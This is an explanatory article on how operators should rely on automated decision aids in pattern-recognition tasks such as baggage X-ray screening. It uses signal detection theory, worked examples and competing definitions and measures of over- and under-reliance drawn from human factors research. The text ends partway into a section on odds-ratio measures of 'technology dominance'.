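# Appropriate Reliance on Decision Aids in Pattern Recognition, and Its Effect on Team Performance

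## What does it mean to rely on a decision aid when looking for a pattern?

Appropriate reliance on decision aids is a topic in human factors research, the field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. A decision aid is an automated system that gives its own judgment of a case to a person, the operator, who then makes the final decision. Researchers treat operator and aid as a team and judge the team by those final decisions. Aids are usually right but not always, so an operator loses information by ignoring a good aid but repeats its mistakes by following it blindly.

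An airport security screener looks at an X-ray image of a passenger's bag and decides within seconds whether to let the bag through or send it to a secondary search, where a colleague tests it for traces of explosive or opens it by hand. Some systems now highlight knives and guns in these images. *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025), from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, tracked screeners' eyes to find out how highlighting affects their search. Suppose the monitor also shows a verdict next to the image, either "knife" or "clear". If the screener thinks there is a blade under the laptop but the verdict is "clear", the screener has to decide how much the verdict should count.

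In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) had participants look for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags. Participants sometimes worked alone and sometimes with an aid that gave its diagnosis as text. The aid's reliability, the share of cases on which the aid alone is right, was 93%.

Other tasks have the same structure. Radiologists read mammograms with software that marks possible tumours. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe experiments in which students saw a photograph of terrain for about three quarters of a second and said whether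 it contained a camouflaged soldier. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, used a simplified radar display on which one of six ships was either hunting the participant's ship or shadowing it. Without an aid, people name the right ship and behaviour about half the time, compared with 8% by guessing. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, mention combat identification (telling friend from foe), but they used much plainer stimuli, patches of blue and orange dots in which one colour had a slight majority.

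Many of these participants were students or online volunteers, but some studies recruit professionals. For example, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz et al., 2019) compared experts with novices.

### Signal detection theory

Most of these tasks require a yes-or-no judgement from uncertain evidence, and psychologists analyse such judgements with signal detection theory. Without the aid, the screener forms an impression of how likely each bag is to hold a knife, and the theory represents that impression as a single number, the evidence. Bags with a knife produce higher numbers on average than harmless bags. But a knife seen end-on may produce a low number and an umbrella frame a high one, so the numbers vary within each group, and on a graph the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The screener sets a threshold, the criterion, and stops every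 bag whose evidence exceeds it.

Since the curves overlap, no criterion sorts the bags perfectly. Stopping a bag that holds a knife is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Stopping a harmless bag is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of knife bags that the screener stops, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless bags stopped. Lowering the criterion raises both rates. To get more hits and fewer false alarms at once, the screener has to distinguish knife bags from harmless ones better, which in the theory means that the curves overlap less.

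The theory therefore splits performance into two measures. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance, in standard deviations, between the peaks of the two curves. The other measure, c, is the position of the criterion relative to the point where the curves cross.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example that can be applied to bag screening. A screener stops 93.32% of the bags with a knife and 30.85% of the harmless ones. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 and c = −½ (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. A d′ of 0 would mean that the screener cannot tell the bags apart. The negative c marks a liberal criterion, a readiness to say "knife"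 on modest evidence. If the same screener becomes cautious and moves to c = +0.5, a conservative criterion, the hit rate drops to 69.15% and the false-alarm rate to 6.68%. d′ is still 2 because the screener demands more evidence but can tell the bags apart as well as before.

This distinction helped explain why radiologists often disagreed about the same X-ray. A president of the Radiological Society of North America reported the disagreements in 1949, and colleagues found them disturbing. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the radiologists disagreed partly because they were using different criteria.

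The formula for d′ holds only if both bell curves have the same width, and in X-ray search they do not. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, instructed 31 professional screeners to stop bags more readily and found that d′ fell, though nothing should have altered their ability. The likely reason is that prohibited items vary in difficulty, which widens the curve for bags that contain one. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure that allows for unequal widths:

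dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the other. It was about 0.6 in earlier studies and 0.5 in a second experiment with 124 security officers. With s at 0.6, a screener could go from 62% hits and 2% false alarms to 82% hits and 16% false alarms just by relaxing the criterion. This would lower d′ from 2.3 to 1.9 but leave dₐ at 1.8. An aid that makes screeners readier to say "knife" could therefore seem to reduce their sensitivity, so a small difference in d′ between aided and unaided screeners is weak evidence by itself that the aid affects sensitivity.

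The same two measures also describe machines. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (2025) sorts 33,819 inspection images by whether the inspector and a contraband detection model each got them right, using an expert's review as the standard. The counts imply that the inspectors rejected 90% of the items they should have rejected and 5% of those they should have cleared, while the model rejected 96% and 20%. The model had lower sensitivity than the inspectors, with a d′ of about 2.6 against 3.0, but it found more contraband because its criterion was far more liberal. Both hit rates may be too high, since the counts include no contraband that both the inspector and the model missed.

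A single reliability figure doesn't show how many targets an aid misses. In Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, professional screeners worked with a simulated explosives detector that was right on 91% of 534 images but marked only 48 of the 64 bombs. A detector that never gave an alarm would have been right on 88% of the images, because most contained no bomb.

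### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Relying on a decision aid means letting its advice settle or shift a decision. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, an attitude that is roughly the expectation that the aid will help when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. Both belong to the operator, whereas reliability is a property of the aid. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. Often they don't, because an operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance.

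A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of decisions. Huegli and colleagues collected both. Their behavioural measure was compliance, the share of alarms after which the screener reports a target, whether or not the alarm was correct. They cite several studies in which compliance did not correlate strongly with stated trust. Patton and colleagues also cite experiments in which a change in an aid's reliability produced no matching change in trust or dependence.

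In a yes-or-no task, reliance changes the outcome only where the operator and the aid would disagree. The inspector and the model disagreed on 6,397 of the 33,819 inspection images. The inspector was right on 4,812 of those and the model on 1,585. Always deferring to the model would have corrected 1,585 errors but added 4,812 new ones, and never deferring would have corrected none. To gain the corrections without the new errors, the inspector has to defer on the right images, which takes some advice discrimination, the ability to tell when the aid is right and when it is wrong.

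The usual terms for getting reliance wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who were writing about automation in general. "Use" is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the system or to make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers did not allow for how rare the danger is. "Abuse" is when designers or managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who do it.

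Lee and See give examples of the cases these terms originally covered. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In both examples, the automation either runs the process or it doesn't. A decision aid gives a verdict in either case, and the operator chooses how much weight to give it. A screener might need slightly less evidence to report a knife when the verdict is "knife" and slightly more when it is "clear", or might simply follow the verdict every time. Lee and See accept that reliance is often a matter of degree but treat it as all-or-nothing for convenience.

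Dzindolet and colleagues applied the terms "disuse" and "misuse" to decision aids, defining them by gains and losses. A rational operator relies on the aid when doing so increases gains or reduces losses. Failing to rely on it then is disuse, and relying on it when it would be better to ignore it is misuse. Researchers still disagree about where appropriate reliance ends, particularly about whether following advice that turns out to be wrong is always misuse.

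### Advice with the case, or after a first judgment

An experimenter can give concurrent advice, which the operator sees with the case or at least before answering. With sequential advice, the operator first commits to a judgment, then sees the aid's verdict and may revise. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, write that decision scientists call the sequential arrangement the "Judge Advisor System". They also describe variants in which the operator must ask for the advice or wait for it.

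Sequential advice reveals more about reliance than concurrent advice, because the screener gives an answer before seeing the aid's verdict. If a screener answers "clear", sees the verdict "knife" and then stops the bag, the advice very probably changed the decision. With concurrent advice there is no first answer, so a screener who sees "knife" and stops the bag may have followed the aid or may have spotted the knife anyway, and the data look identical. The soldier experiments had this problem when the aid's "present" or "absent" came before the student's answer. Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse by how often students erred when the aid was wrong, but that figure also includes students who would have missed the soldier without any aid.

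Researchers who use concurrent advice can add trials without the aid, as Boskemper and colleagues did. Comparing the two kinds of trial shows how far the aid changed performance overall, but not which decisions it changed. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues (2024) also include the operator's own prediction. They assume that the operator could judge every case unaided and consults the advice before deciding. They can then calculate the best performance possible from combining the operator's and the aid's predictions, and compare the team's results with it.

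Sequential advice is not always the better choice. Asking for a first answer takes time, and staff at a checkpoint have little to spare. It may also change the behaviour being studied, since people who have already committed to an answer can treat advice differently from people who have not.

### What counts as a good result

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, can be a misleading measure of a team's performance when targets are rare. For example, three teams with the same sensitivity (d′ = 2) might each screen 1,000 bags, 50 of which contain a knife.

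| Criterion (c) | Knives missed | Harmless bags stopped | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (liberal) | 3 | 293 | 70% |
| 0 | 8 | 151 | 84% |
| +0.5 (conservative) | 15 | 63 | 92% |

The conservative team has the best accuracy but misses the most knives. A team that let every bag through would be right 95% of the time but would miss every knife. Which team does best depends on how serious each kind of error is. With these numbers, the liberal team does better than the conservative one if a missed knife is worse than 19 needless searches. Laboratory studies often stipulate how serious the errors are, as Dzindolet and colleagues did when they told their students that both were equally serious, but an airport can't do that. According to Huegli and colleagues, current explosives detectors for cabin bags find 75% to 90% of bombs and give false alarms on 6% to 20% of other bags. Because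 so many false alarms slow the checkpoint down, some countries have screeners judge each alarm on the screen instead of sending every marked bag to secondary search. How much the screeners rely on the detector then determines both how many bombs get through and how long the queue is.

How people rely on an aid affects their speed as well as their accuracy. Huegli and colleagues gave their screeners 15 seconds per image, and a screener who accepts the aid's verdict unchecked saves the time it would take to compare it with the image. In Patton and colleagues' ship task, the aid both raised accuracy and shortened response times, although detection still fell short of what was possible.

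Patton and colleagues argue that a team's performance, however it is measured, should be compared with both the operator working alone and the aid working alone. If the aid is more accurate than the operator, the operator can beat their unaided performance just by accepting every verdict. Steyvers and Kumar point out that it is then unclear why a person should be involved at all, except for ethical or legal reasons. They find it more interesting when the team outperforms both the operator and the aid, which researchers call complementarity or complementary performance.

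## When is reliance on the aid appropriate?

Lee and See's review has "appropriate reliance" in its subtitle but never defines the term. The review instead gives examples of inappropriate reliance, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Later researchers have supplied definitions, in which four ideas recur. An operator's decisions can show too much reliance on the aid according to one of these ideas but not according to another.

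### Four definitions

Many researchers hold that the operator should follow the aid when it is right and not when it is wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that to make up for an AI's mistakes, a person has to accept its recommendations if and only if they are correct. Accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses the same definition in an experiment with an AI that was right on 75% of trials, counting reliance on a trial as appropriate if the participant accepted correct advice or overrode incorrect advice.

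Lee and See themselves focus on calibration, the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. They add that trust should have good resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. It should also be specific to the function and the moment. For example, a screener might have good reason to trust an aid's "knife" verdicts more than its "clear" verdicts, or to trust it less when bags are tightly packed. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) plan to measure this match with a game in which players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt. Players can hand any share of the work to an automated agent that sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time. The researchers will then compare the share handed over, the player's stated trust and the agent's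 capability.

A third group of researchers focuses on whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, credit Schemmer and colleagues with the view that appropriate reliance is the ability to do this and to act on the difference. An operator who happens to agree with a correct aid has not shown this ability. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use sequential advice, which comes after the person's first answer, and count only the cases where the two differ. They score how often people give up a wrong answer for correct advice and how often they keep a correct answer against wrong advice. Confusingly, they reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for teams that achieve complementary performance. They accept that a task with other legal or ethical requirements might need a different standard.

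Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the outcome definition, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two examined whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision. Some studies mix the first two approaches. For example, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines ideal reliance by outcome (relying on the AI when it is correct and not otherwise) but then sorts decisions by whether the user's first answer was right.

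Under the last definition, reliance is appropriate whenever following the aid has the better expected payoff, given what the operator can know at the time. The rational operator described by Dzindolet and colleagues follows this rule. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this "strategy-graded" reliance, as opposed to "outcome-graded" reliance.

Guo and colleagues define appropriate reliance precisely in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They imagine a decision maker who sees the case, the operator's own answer and the aid's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given all of that. This decision maker always picks the answer with the higher expected score. The reliance level is the share of disagreements between operator and aid in which the final decision matches the aid's answer, and the appropriate level is the imagined decision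 maker's. An operator above that level over-relies on the aid, and one below it under-relies. Over-reliance in this sense is a pattern over many cases, so the term doesn't apply to a single decision.

Whether an operator should rely on the aid depends on what the operator can know, and Fok and Weld consider several cases. If the operator knows only how accurate each of them has been overall, the best policy is to always follow the more accurate one, and the team can't do better than that party. Knowing something about the case helps more. Experienced photographers, for example, let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to be wrong. The recommendation itself can also help the operator decide when to rely on the aid. If an aid rarely gives false alarms, the operator can accept its alarms and scrutinize the cases it clears. Fok and Weld think an explanation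 from the AI seldom helps further unless it lets the operator check the answer.

### One aid, judged four ways

Suppose that 1,000 bags go through a checkpoint and half of them contain a knife. The aid is right on 90% of the bags and the operator, working alone, is right on 80%. These rates are the same for bags with and without a knife. The only evidence that the aid is wrong about a particular bag is the operator's own answer, and the operator's confidence in that answer adds no information. If their errors are independent, the aid and the operator disagree on 260 bags. The aid is right on 180 of those and the operator on 80. Both are wrong on another 20 bags.

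| What the operator does when they disagree | Correct decisions | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Keeps own answer a quarter of the time, at random | 875 | 80 | 45 |
| Keeps own answer half of the time, at random | 850 | 60 | 90 |
| Always keeps own answer | 800 | 20 | 180 |

If both kinds of error are equally serious, the operator maximizes expected payoff by always following the aid, which is right in 69% of their disagreements. This holds even if their mistakes are related, because the aid is right in 100 more disagreements than the operator however much the mistakes overlap. Schemmer and colleagues cite a similar example from Wang and colleagues, in which the automation is right 99% of the time and the human 50%, so always relying on the automation is appropriate.

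Judged by outcome, the same operator over-relied on the aid for 100 bags, or one in ten. The counting rule of Schemmer and colleagues, which requires a recorded first answer, gives 80, because the operator would have been wrong on the other 20 anyway.

Calibration gives less guidance. An operator who expects the aid to be right nine times in ten has perfectly calibrated trust, but this doesn't say what to do with the next bag. It would be a mistake to match use to capability literally by accepting 90% of the verdicts. Schoeffer and colleagues show why, for a yes-or-no task in which the operator is as likely to reject correct advice as wrong advice:

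expected accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × A

Here a is the aid's accuracy and A is the share of its advice that the operator accepts. If the aid is better than chance, accuracy rises with each additional piece of advice the operator accepts. With a at 0.9, an operator who reverses one verdict in ten at random is right on 82% of cases, but would be right on 90% by accepting them all. Yet Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest using "over-reliance" for any A above a, so by their definition this operator would be most accurate when over-relying.

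The example is also a problem for the discrimination view. Schemmer and colleagues agree that if an aid's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow it when it is better than they are. But the team then does only as well as the aid, which falls short of their own standard for appropriate reliance, and no other behaviour would meet that standard with these 1,000 bags. Raees and Papangelis say that following a more accurate system on everything is not appropriate, because users are merely complying. That makes sense if "appropriate reliance" describes a skill, but it is poor advice to an operator who has no way to exercise that skill.

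Even perfect discrimination doesn't guarantee a good result when there are many possible answers. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. One person is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. Both accept the AI's advice whenever it is right and reject it whenever it is wrong, and their teams are 82% and 55% accurate. Perfect discrimination does guarantee the right answer in a yes-or-no task, because knowing that the advice is wrong reveals the right answer. It might not in Patton and colleagues' radar task, which has twelve possible answers.

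### The hindsight objection

Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcome for two reasons. First, nobody can tell whether reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment went badly. Second, identical decisions can get different grades. Suppose two people apply for a loan with the same details, and the AI predicts that neither will default. If one repays and the other doesn't, the lender's reliance on the AI is graded appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second.

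The loan example supports their argument somewhat better than a baggage-screening example would. The default hasn't happened yet when the lender decides, but the knife is already in the bag, and a better screener, or the same one with more time, might see that the "clear" verdict is wrong. How far the objection applies to pattern recognition therefore depends on how many of the aid's errors an operator could have caught. A student who sees a photograph for three quarters of a second can catch few of them, while a radiologist who can go back to the scan may catch more.

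Guo and colleagues raise a different problem, which the second row of the table illustrates. That team gets 875 bags right, more than the operator alone but fewer than the aid alone. It would do better by following the aid more, so it seems to under-rely. But 80 of its 125 errors come from accepting wrong advice and only 45 from rejecting correct advice, which suggests that over-reliance is the bigger problem. Making operators more sceptical in response would move the team down a row, to 850. According to Guo and colleagues, published experiments show this contradiction too. They think the outcome definition fails to separate two things an operator can get wrong: how often the aid is right in general, and whether to follow it in a particular case.

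The same criticism applies to the soldier experiments. By Dzindolet and colleagues' own definition, the students misused the aid only if they should have ignored it more often, and a high error rate on the trials where the aid was wrong doesn't show that they should have.

### What the outcome definition has going for it

The contradiction comes from comparing the two kinds of error with each other, and it disappears when they are added together. In a yes-or-no task, an operator can be correct only by accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. The share of decisions that are appropriate, judged by outcome, therefore equals accuracy, and always following the aid gives the highest share too.

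*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows both the use and the limits of the total rate of appropriate reliance. Participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct on about two thirds of those. Their reliance was thus appropriate on 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice. The rate also differed between conditions. In one condition, participants accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. In another, they accepted 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode 35.4% of the incorrect advice. Appropriate reliance was therefore about five percentage points higher in the second condition, but only because participants accepted more advice of both kinds, not because they were better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

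The best argument for the outcome definition is that it counts the errors people care about. A knife that gets through is dangerous whether or not the screener could have spotted it. To count such errors, a researcher needs only the aid's verdict, the final decision and the truth. The payoff definition also requires a model of what the operator could have known, which is hard to build when every image is different, because nobody can count how often the aid is right on images exactly like this one. Guo and colleagues get around this with two estimates. Grouping similar cases together understates what an ideal decision maker could achieve. Treating the recorded data as the full truth about the task overstates it, because if each image occurs once, the imagined decision maker in effect knows every answer, and the payoff definition then depends on hindsight too.

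Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason to track outcomes. A physician who would have found a cancer alone but misses it because of the AI's advice has made a different kind of error from one who would have missed it anyway. The first physician's patient has a grievance even if following the AI was the sensible policy. The plain outcome definition can't distinguish these two physicians unless they gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice.

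On balance, the payoff definition is better for telling operators what to do and for judging whether they did it well. Researchers still need outcomes to find out what harm the team did and which errors a better display or better training might prevent. But they go wrong when they count accepted errors as over-reliance and conclude that people should rely less on the aid.

### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

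So far both kinds of error have cost the same. Suppose instead that a missed knife is k times as bad as a needless search, and let p be the probability of a knife given both the operator's impression and the aid's verdict. Letting the bag through has an expected cost of p × k, and stopping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The operator should therefore stop the bag when

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If a miss and a needless search are equally bad, the threshold is one half. When the operator thinks one of the 1,000 bags contains a knife and the aid's verdict is "clear", p is 31%, so the operator should accept the verdict. But once a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless search, the threshold drops below 31% and the operator should overrule the aid. If a miss is ten times as bad, the team should stop every bag that either the operator or the aid considers suspicious. It then misses 10 knives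 instead of 50 and stops 140 harmless bags instead of 50. Counting each miss as ten needless searches, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 550 needless searches to 240.

This better policy is less accurate, with 850 correct decisions instead of 900. It would also look like serious under-reliance in an unweighted count by outcome, because the operator rejects 90 correct "clear" verdicts to catch 40 wrong ones. Giving each miss ten times the weight would fix the count, but the researcher would then have to decide how bad each kind of error is, as with the payoff definition.

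How much the operator should rely on the aid also depends on its verdict. When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should accept every "knife" verdict but overrule "clear" whenever they see a knife themselves. Similarly, *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, argues that studies of systems that tell soldiers friend from foe need to measure reliance on "friendly" separately from reliance on "unknown", since an unknown soldier may or may not be a friend.

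How rare the targets are matters as much as how bad each kind of error is. If only 50 of the 1,000 bags contain a knife, with the same aid and operator, a "clear" verdict is far more likely to be right. When the operator sees a knife and the aid doesn't, p is 2.3%, so overruling the aid is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 43 times as bad as a needless search. When the aid reports a knife and the operator sees none, p is 10.6%, so stopping the bag is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 8 times as bad. Always following the aid is therefore best when a miss is between about 8 and 43 times as bad as a needless search. If the two errors were equally bad, always following the aid would be a mistake because most of its alarms are false, even though it is still right 90% of the time.

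Guo and colleagues' framework can handle all of this because it accepts any scoring rule. It also measures a mistake by how much worse the chosen option was than the alternative, so a wrong choice between two nearly equal options counts for little. But someone has to supply the rule, which affects what counts as appropriate reliance. Suppose a screener at a checkpoint where knives are this rare overrules the aid's "clear" on their own impression. If a miss is as bad as 20 searches, the screener under-relies on the aid. If a miss is as bad as 100 searches, the screener is right to overrule it, and a colleague who defers to the aid over-relies.

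## How is appropriate reliance measured?

Most measures of reliance count decisions, and an invented example shows how far they can differ. An operator screens 200 bags, half of which contain a knife, and answers twice for each bag, first alone and then after seeing the aid's answer. As at the checkpoint with 1,000 bags, the operator alone is right on 80% of the bags and the aid on 90%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, though, this operator switches selectively, adopting the aid's answer on half of the bags where the aid is right and on a quarter of those where it is wrong.

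| First answer and verdict | Bags | Operator switches | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 144 | 0 | 144 |
| Only the operator right | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Only the aid right | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The team is right on 174 bags, or 87%, which is better than the operator alone but worse than the aid alone.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction:

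agreement fraction = final decisions that match the aid's verdict / all decisions

The agreement fraction is 85% here, because the operator's first answer already matched the aid's verdict on 148 bags and the operator switched to the aid's verdict on another 22. But an operator who never looked at the verdicts would still score 74%. An operator and an aid that are both usually right will usually agree, so a high agreement fraction is weak evidence that the aid had any influence.

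In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' agreement with AI to the AI's influence on their decisions, using four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed on up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied considerably and was greatest for X-rays. Clinicians reading MRI scans tended to stick to their first answers, which reduced the AI's potential benefit.

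The agreement fraction also doesn't measure whether the accepted advice was right. It would be 85% whether all 22 switches were to correct verdicts or the operator accepted all 16 wrong verdicts and only 6 correct ones. The team would have been right on 91% of the bags in the first case and 75% in the second. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with a wider range, in which an AI is right on seven cases out of ten and a person accepts its advice on seven. The person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they accept.

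The switch fraction leaves out the cases where the two agreed from the start:

switch fraction = switches to the aid's answer / initial disagreements

In the example, the switch fraction is 22 out of 52, or 42%. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, restrict their measures of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements because the other cases don't clearly show reliance. Since the switch fraction doesn't show whether switching helped, they also report accuracy on the disagreements alone. The operator gets 30 of the 52 right, or 58%. For comparison, always keeping the first answer would give 31%, and always adopting the aid's would give 69%.

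When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a screener puts the chance of a knife at 30%, the aid puts it at 90%, and the screener settles on 60%. The weight of advice is the screener's 30-point shift divided by the initial 60-point gap, or 0.5. With yes-or-no answers, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and its average is the switch fraction. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so it can't measure any confidence a screener gains because the aid agrees. Because the formula uses absolute values, a screener who reacts against the advice and drops from 30% to 10% gets a weight of 0.33, the same as one who rises to 50%.

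Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the weight of advice is the only one of these three measures that extends to numerical estimates. They think none of the usual measures works well for free text. A radiologist might keep half the sentences of an AI-drafted report and rewrite the others, so there is no single verdict to accept or reject. For such cases they suggest measuring how much the user's version differs from the AI's.

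### Error rates when the aid is wrong and when it is right

Many studies sort final decisions by whether the aid was right, which doesn't require a first answer:

over-reliance rate = wrong decisions when the aid is wrong / cases where the aid is wrong

under-reliance rate = wrong decisions when the aid is right / cases where the aid is right

The operator in the example gets more bags wrong by rejecting good advice (18) than by accepting bad advice (4). The operator's error rate is still higher when the aid is wrong (8 of 20 bags, or 40%) than when it is right (18 of 180, or 10%). Comparing these rates makes over-reliance look like the bigger problem because it ignores that the aid is right nine times as often as it is wrong. The 40% also includes 4 bags that the operator had wrong before seeing the aid's verdict.

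As with the 1,000 bags, making the operator more sceptical would make the team less accurate. If the operator switched half as often, whether the aid was right or wrong, the over-reliance rate would drop from 40% to 30%, but the team's accuracy would drop from 87% to 83.5%.

Like the misuse figures from the soldier experiments, these rates count errors that the aid did not cause. An operator who never saw the verdicts would still be wrong on 4 of the 20 bags, an "over-reliance" rate of 20%. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, consider this the main problem with the approach.

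The problem gets worse if the operator and the aid err on the same hard cases. Suppose the aid's errors are mostly on bags that are difficult for anyone, so that both are wrong on 12 bags instead of 4. If each is as accurate overall as before, only the operator is right on 8 bags and only the aid on 28. Suppose the operator still switches to correct advice half of the time and to wrong advice a quarter of the time. The over-reliance rate is now 14 out of 20, or 70%, which is 30 percentage points higher even though the operator treats the aid the same way.

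Something similar happened in a Swedish study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care physicians and medical students, who had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind it. Participants then saw the same images in a new order, with advice they believed came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the advice and made it wrong for three images.

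On the three images where the advice was wrong, participants erred 75% of the time with the advice and 59% of the time without it. Their error rate without advice on the other 18 images was 33%. The wrong advice did harm, but it doesn't account for most of the errors that would be counted as over-reliance.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The two scores that Schemmer and colleagues use avoid both problems, because they cover only the cases where exactly one of the two, the person's first answer or the AI's advice, was right:

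relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected by following the aid / wrong first answers where the aid was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept / right first answers where the aid was wrong

In the example, RAIR is 18/36, or 50%, and RSR is 12/16, or 75%. An operator who ignored the aid would have a RAIR of 0% and an RSR of 100%, which correctly shows that the aid had no influence. Both measures also stay the same in the version of the example where the operator and the aid misjudge the hard bags.

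Neither measure alone shows advice discrimination, because an operator can get a perfect RSR by never switching and a perfect RAIR by always switching. A better test is to compare how often the operator switches when the aid is right (RAIR) with how often they switch when it is wrong (100% minus RSR). These are 50% and 25% in the example, so the operator has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

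This comparison leads to a different interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. One group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. In the other group, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. An RSR of 72% means that people switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice, so they didn't switch much and hardly distinguished correct advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice and the low RAIR as a sign of severe under-reliance.

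Switching so little was not clearly a mistake, either. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers had chosen the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Participants were right on 55.5% by themselves, so always following the AI would have made them less accurate.

With highlighting, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR fell to 69%, so the gap between the rates of switching to correct advice and switching to wrong advice grew from about 1 percentage point to about 8. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people can't just have followed the AI more often, since this would have lowered RSR significantly. But RSR did fall a little, and each of the four percentages has a standard error of about 3 points, so the wider gap could easily be due to chance.

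*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tests more directly whether explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on how often participants accepted advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

RAIR and RSR also depend on few cases. Only 16 of the 200 bags count towards RSR in the example. In the hotel review experiment, each participant saw eight correct and eight incorrect pieces of advice and was right a little over half of the time without advice, so each measure was based on about four reviews per person. Researchers can get more cases for RSR by selecting ones on which the aid is wrong, but the aid is then less reliable in the experiment than in normal use. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people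 over-rely on very accurate aids and under-rely on poor ones, so selecting cases this way may change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

The two measures affect the team's result by different amounts. If the operator in the example improved RAIR by 25 percentage points, the team would get 9 more bags right. The same improvement in RSR would add only 4.

### Odds ratios for "technology dominance"

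Cabitza and colleagues proposed another set of measures in 2023 to show how far a technology dominates its user's decisions and whether that makes the decisions better or worse. They name all eight combinations of right and wrong answers, but the names can be confusing. For instance, someone who corrects a mistake by following good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance".

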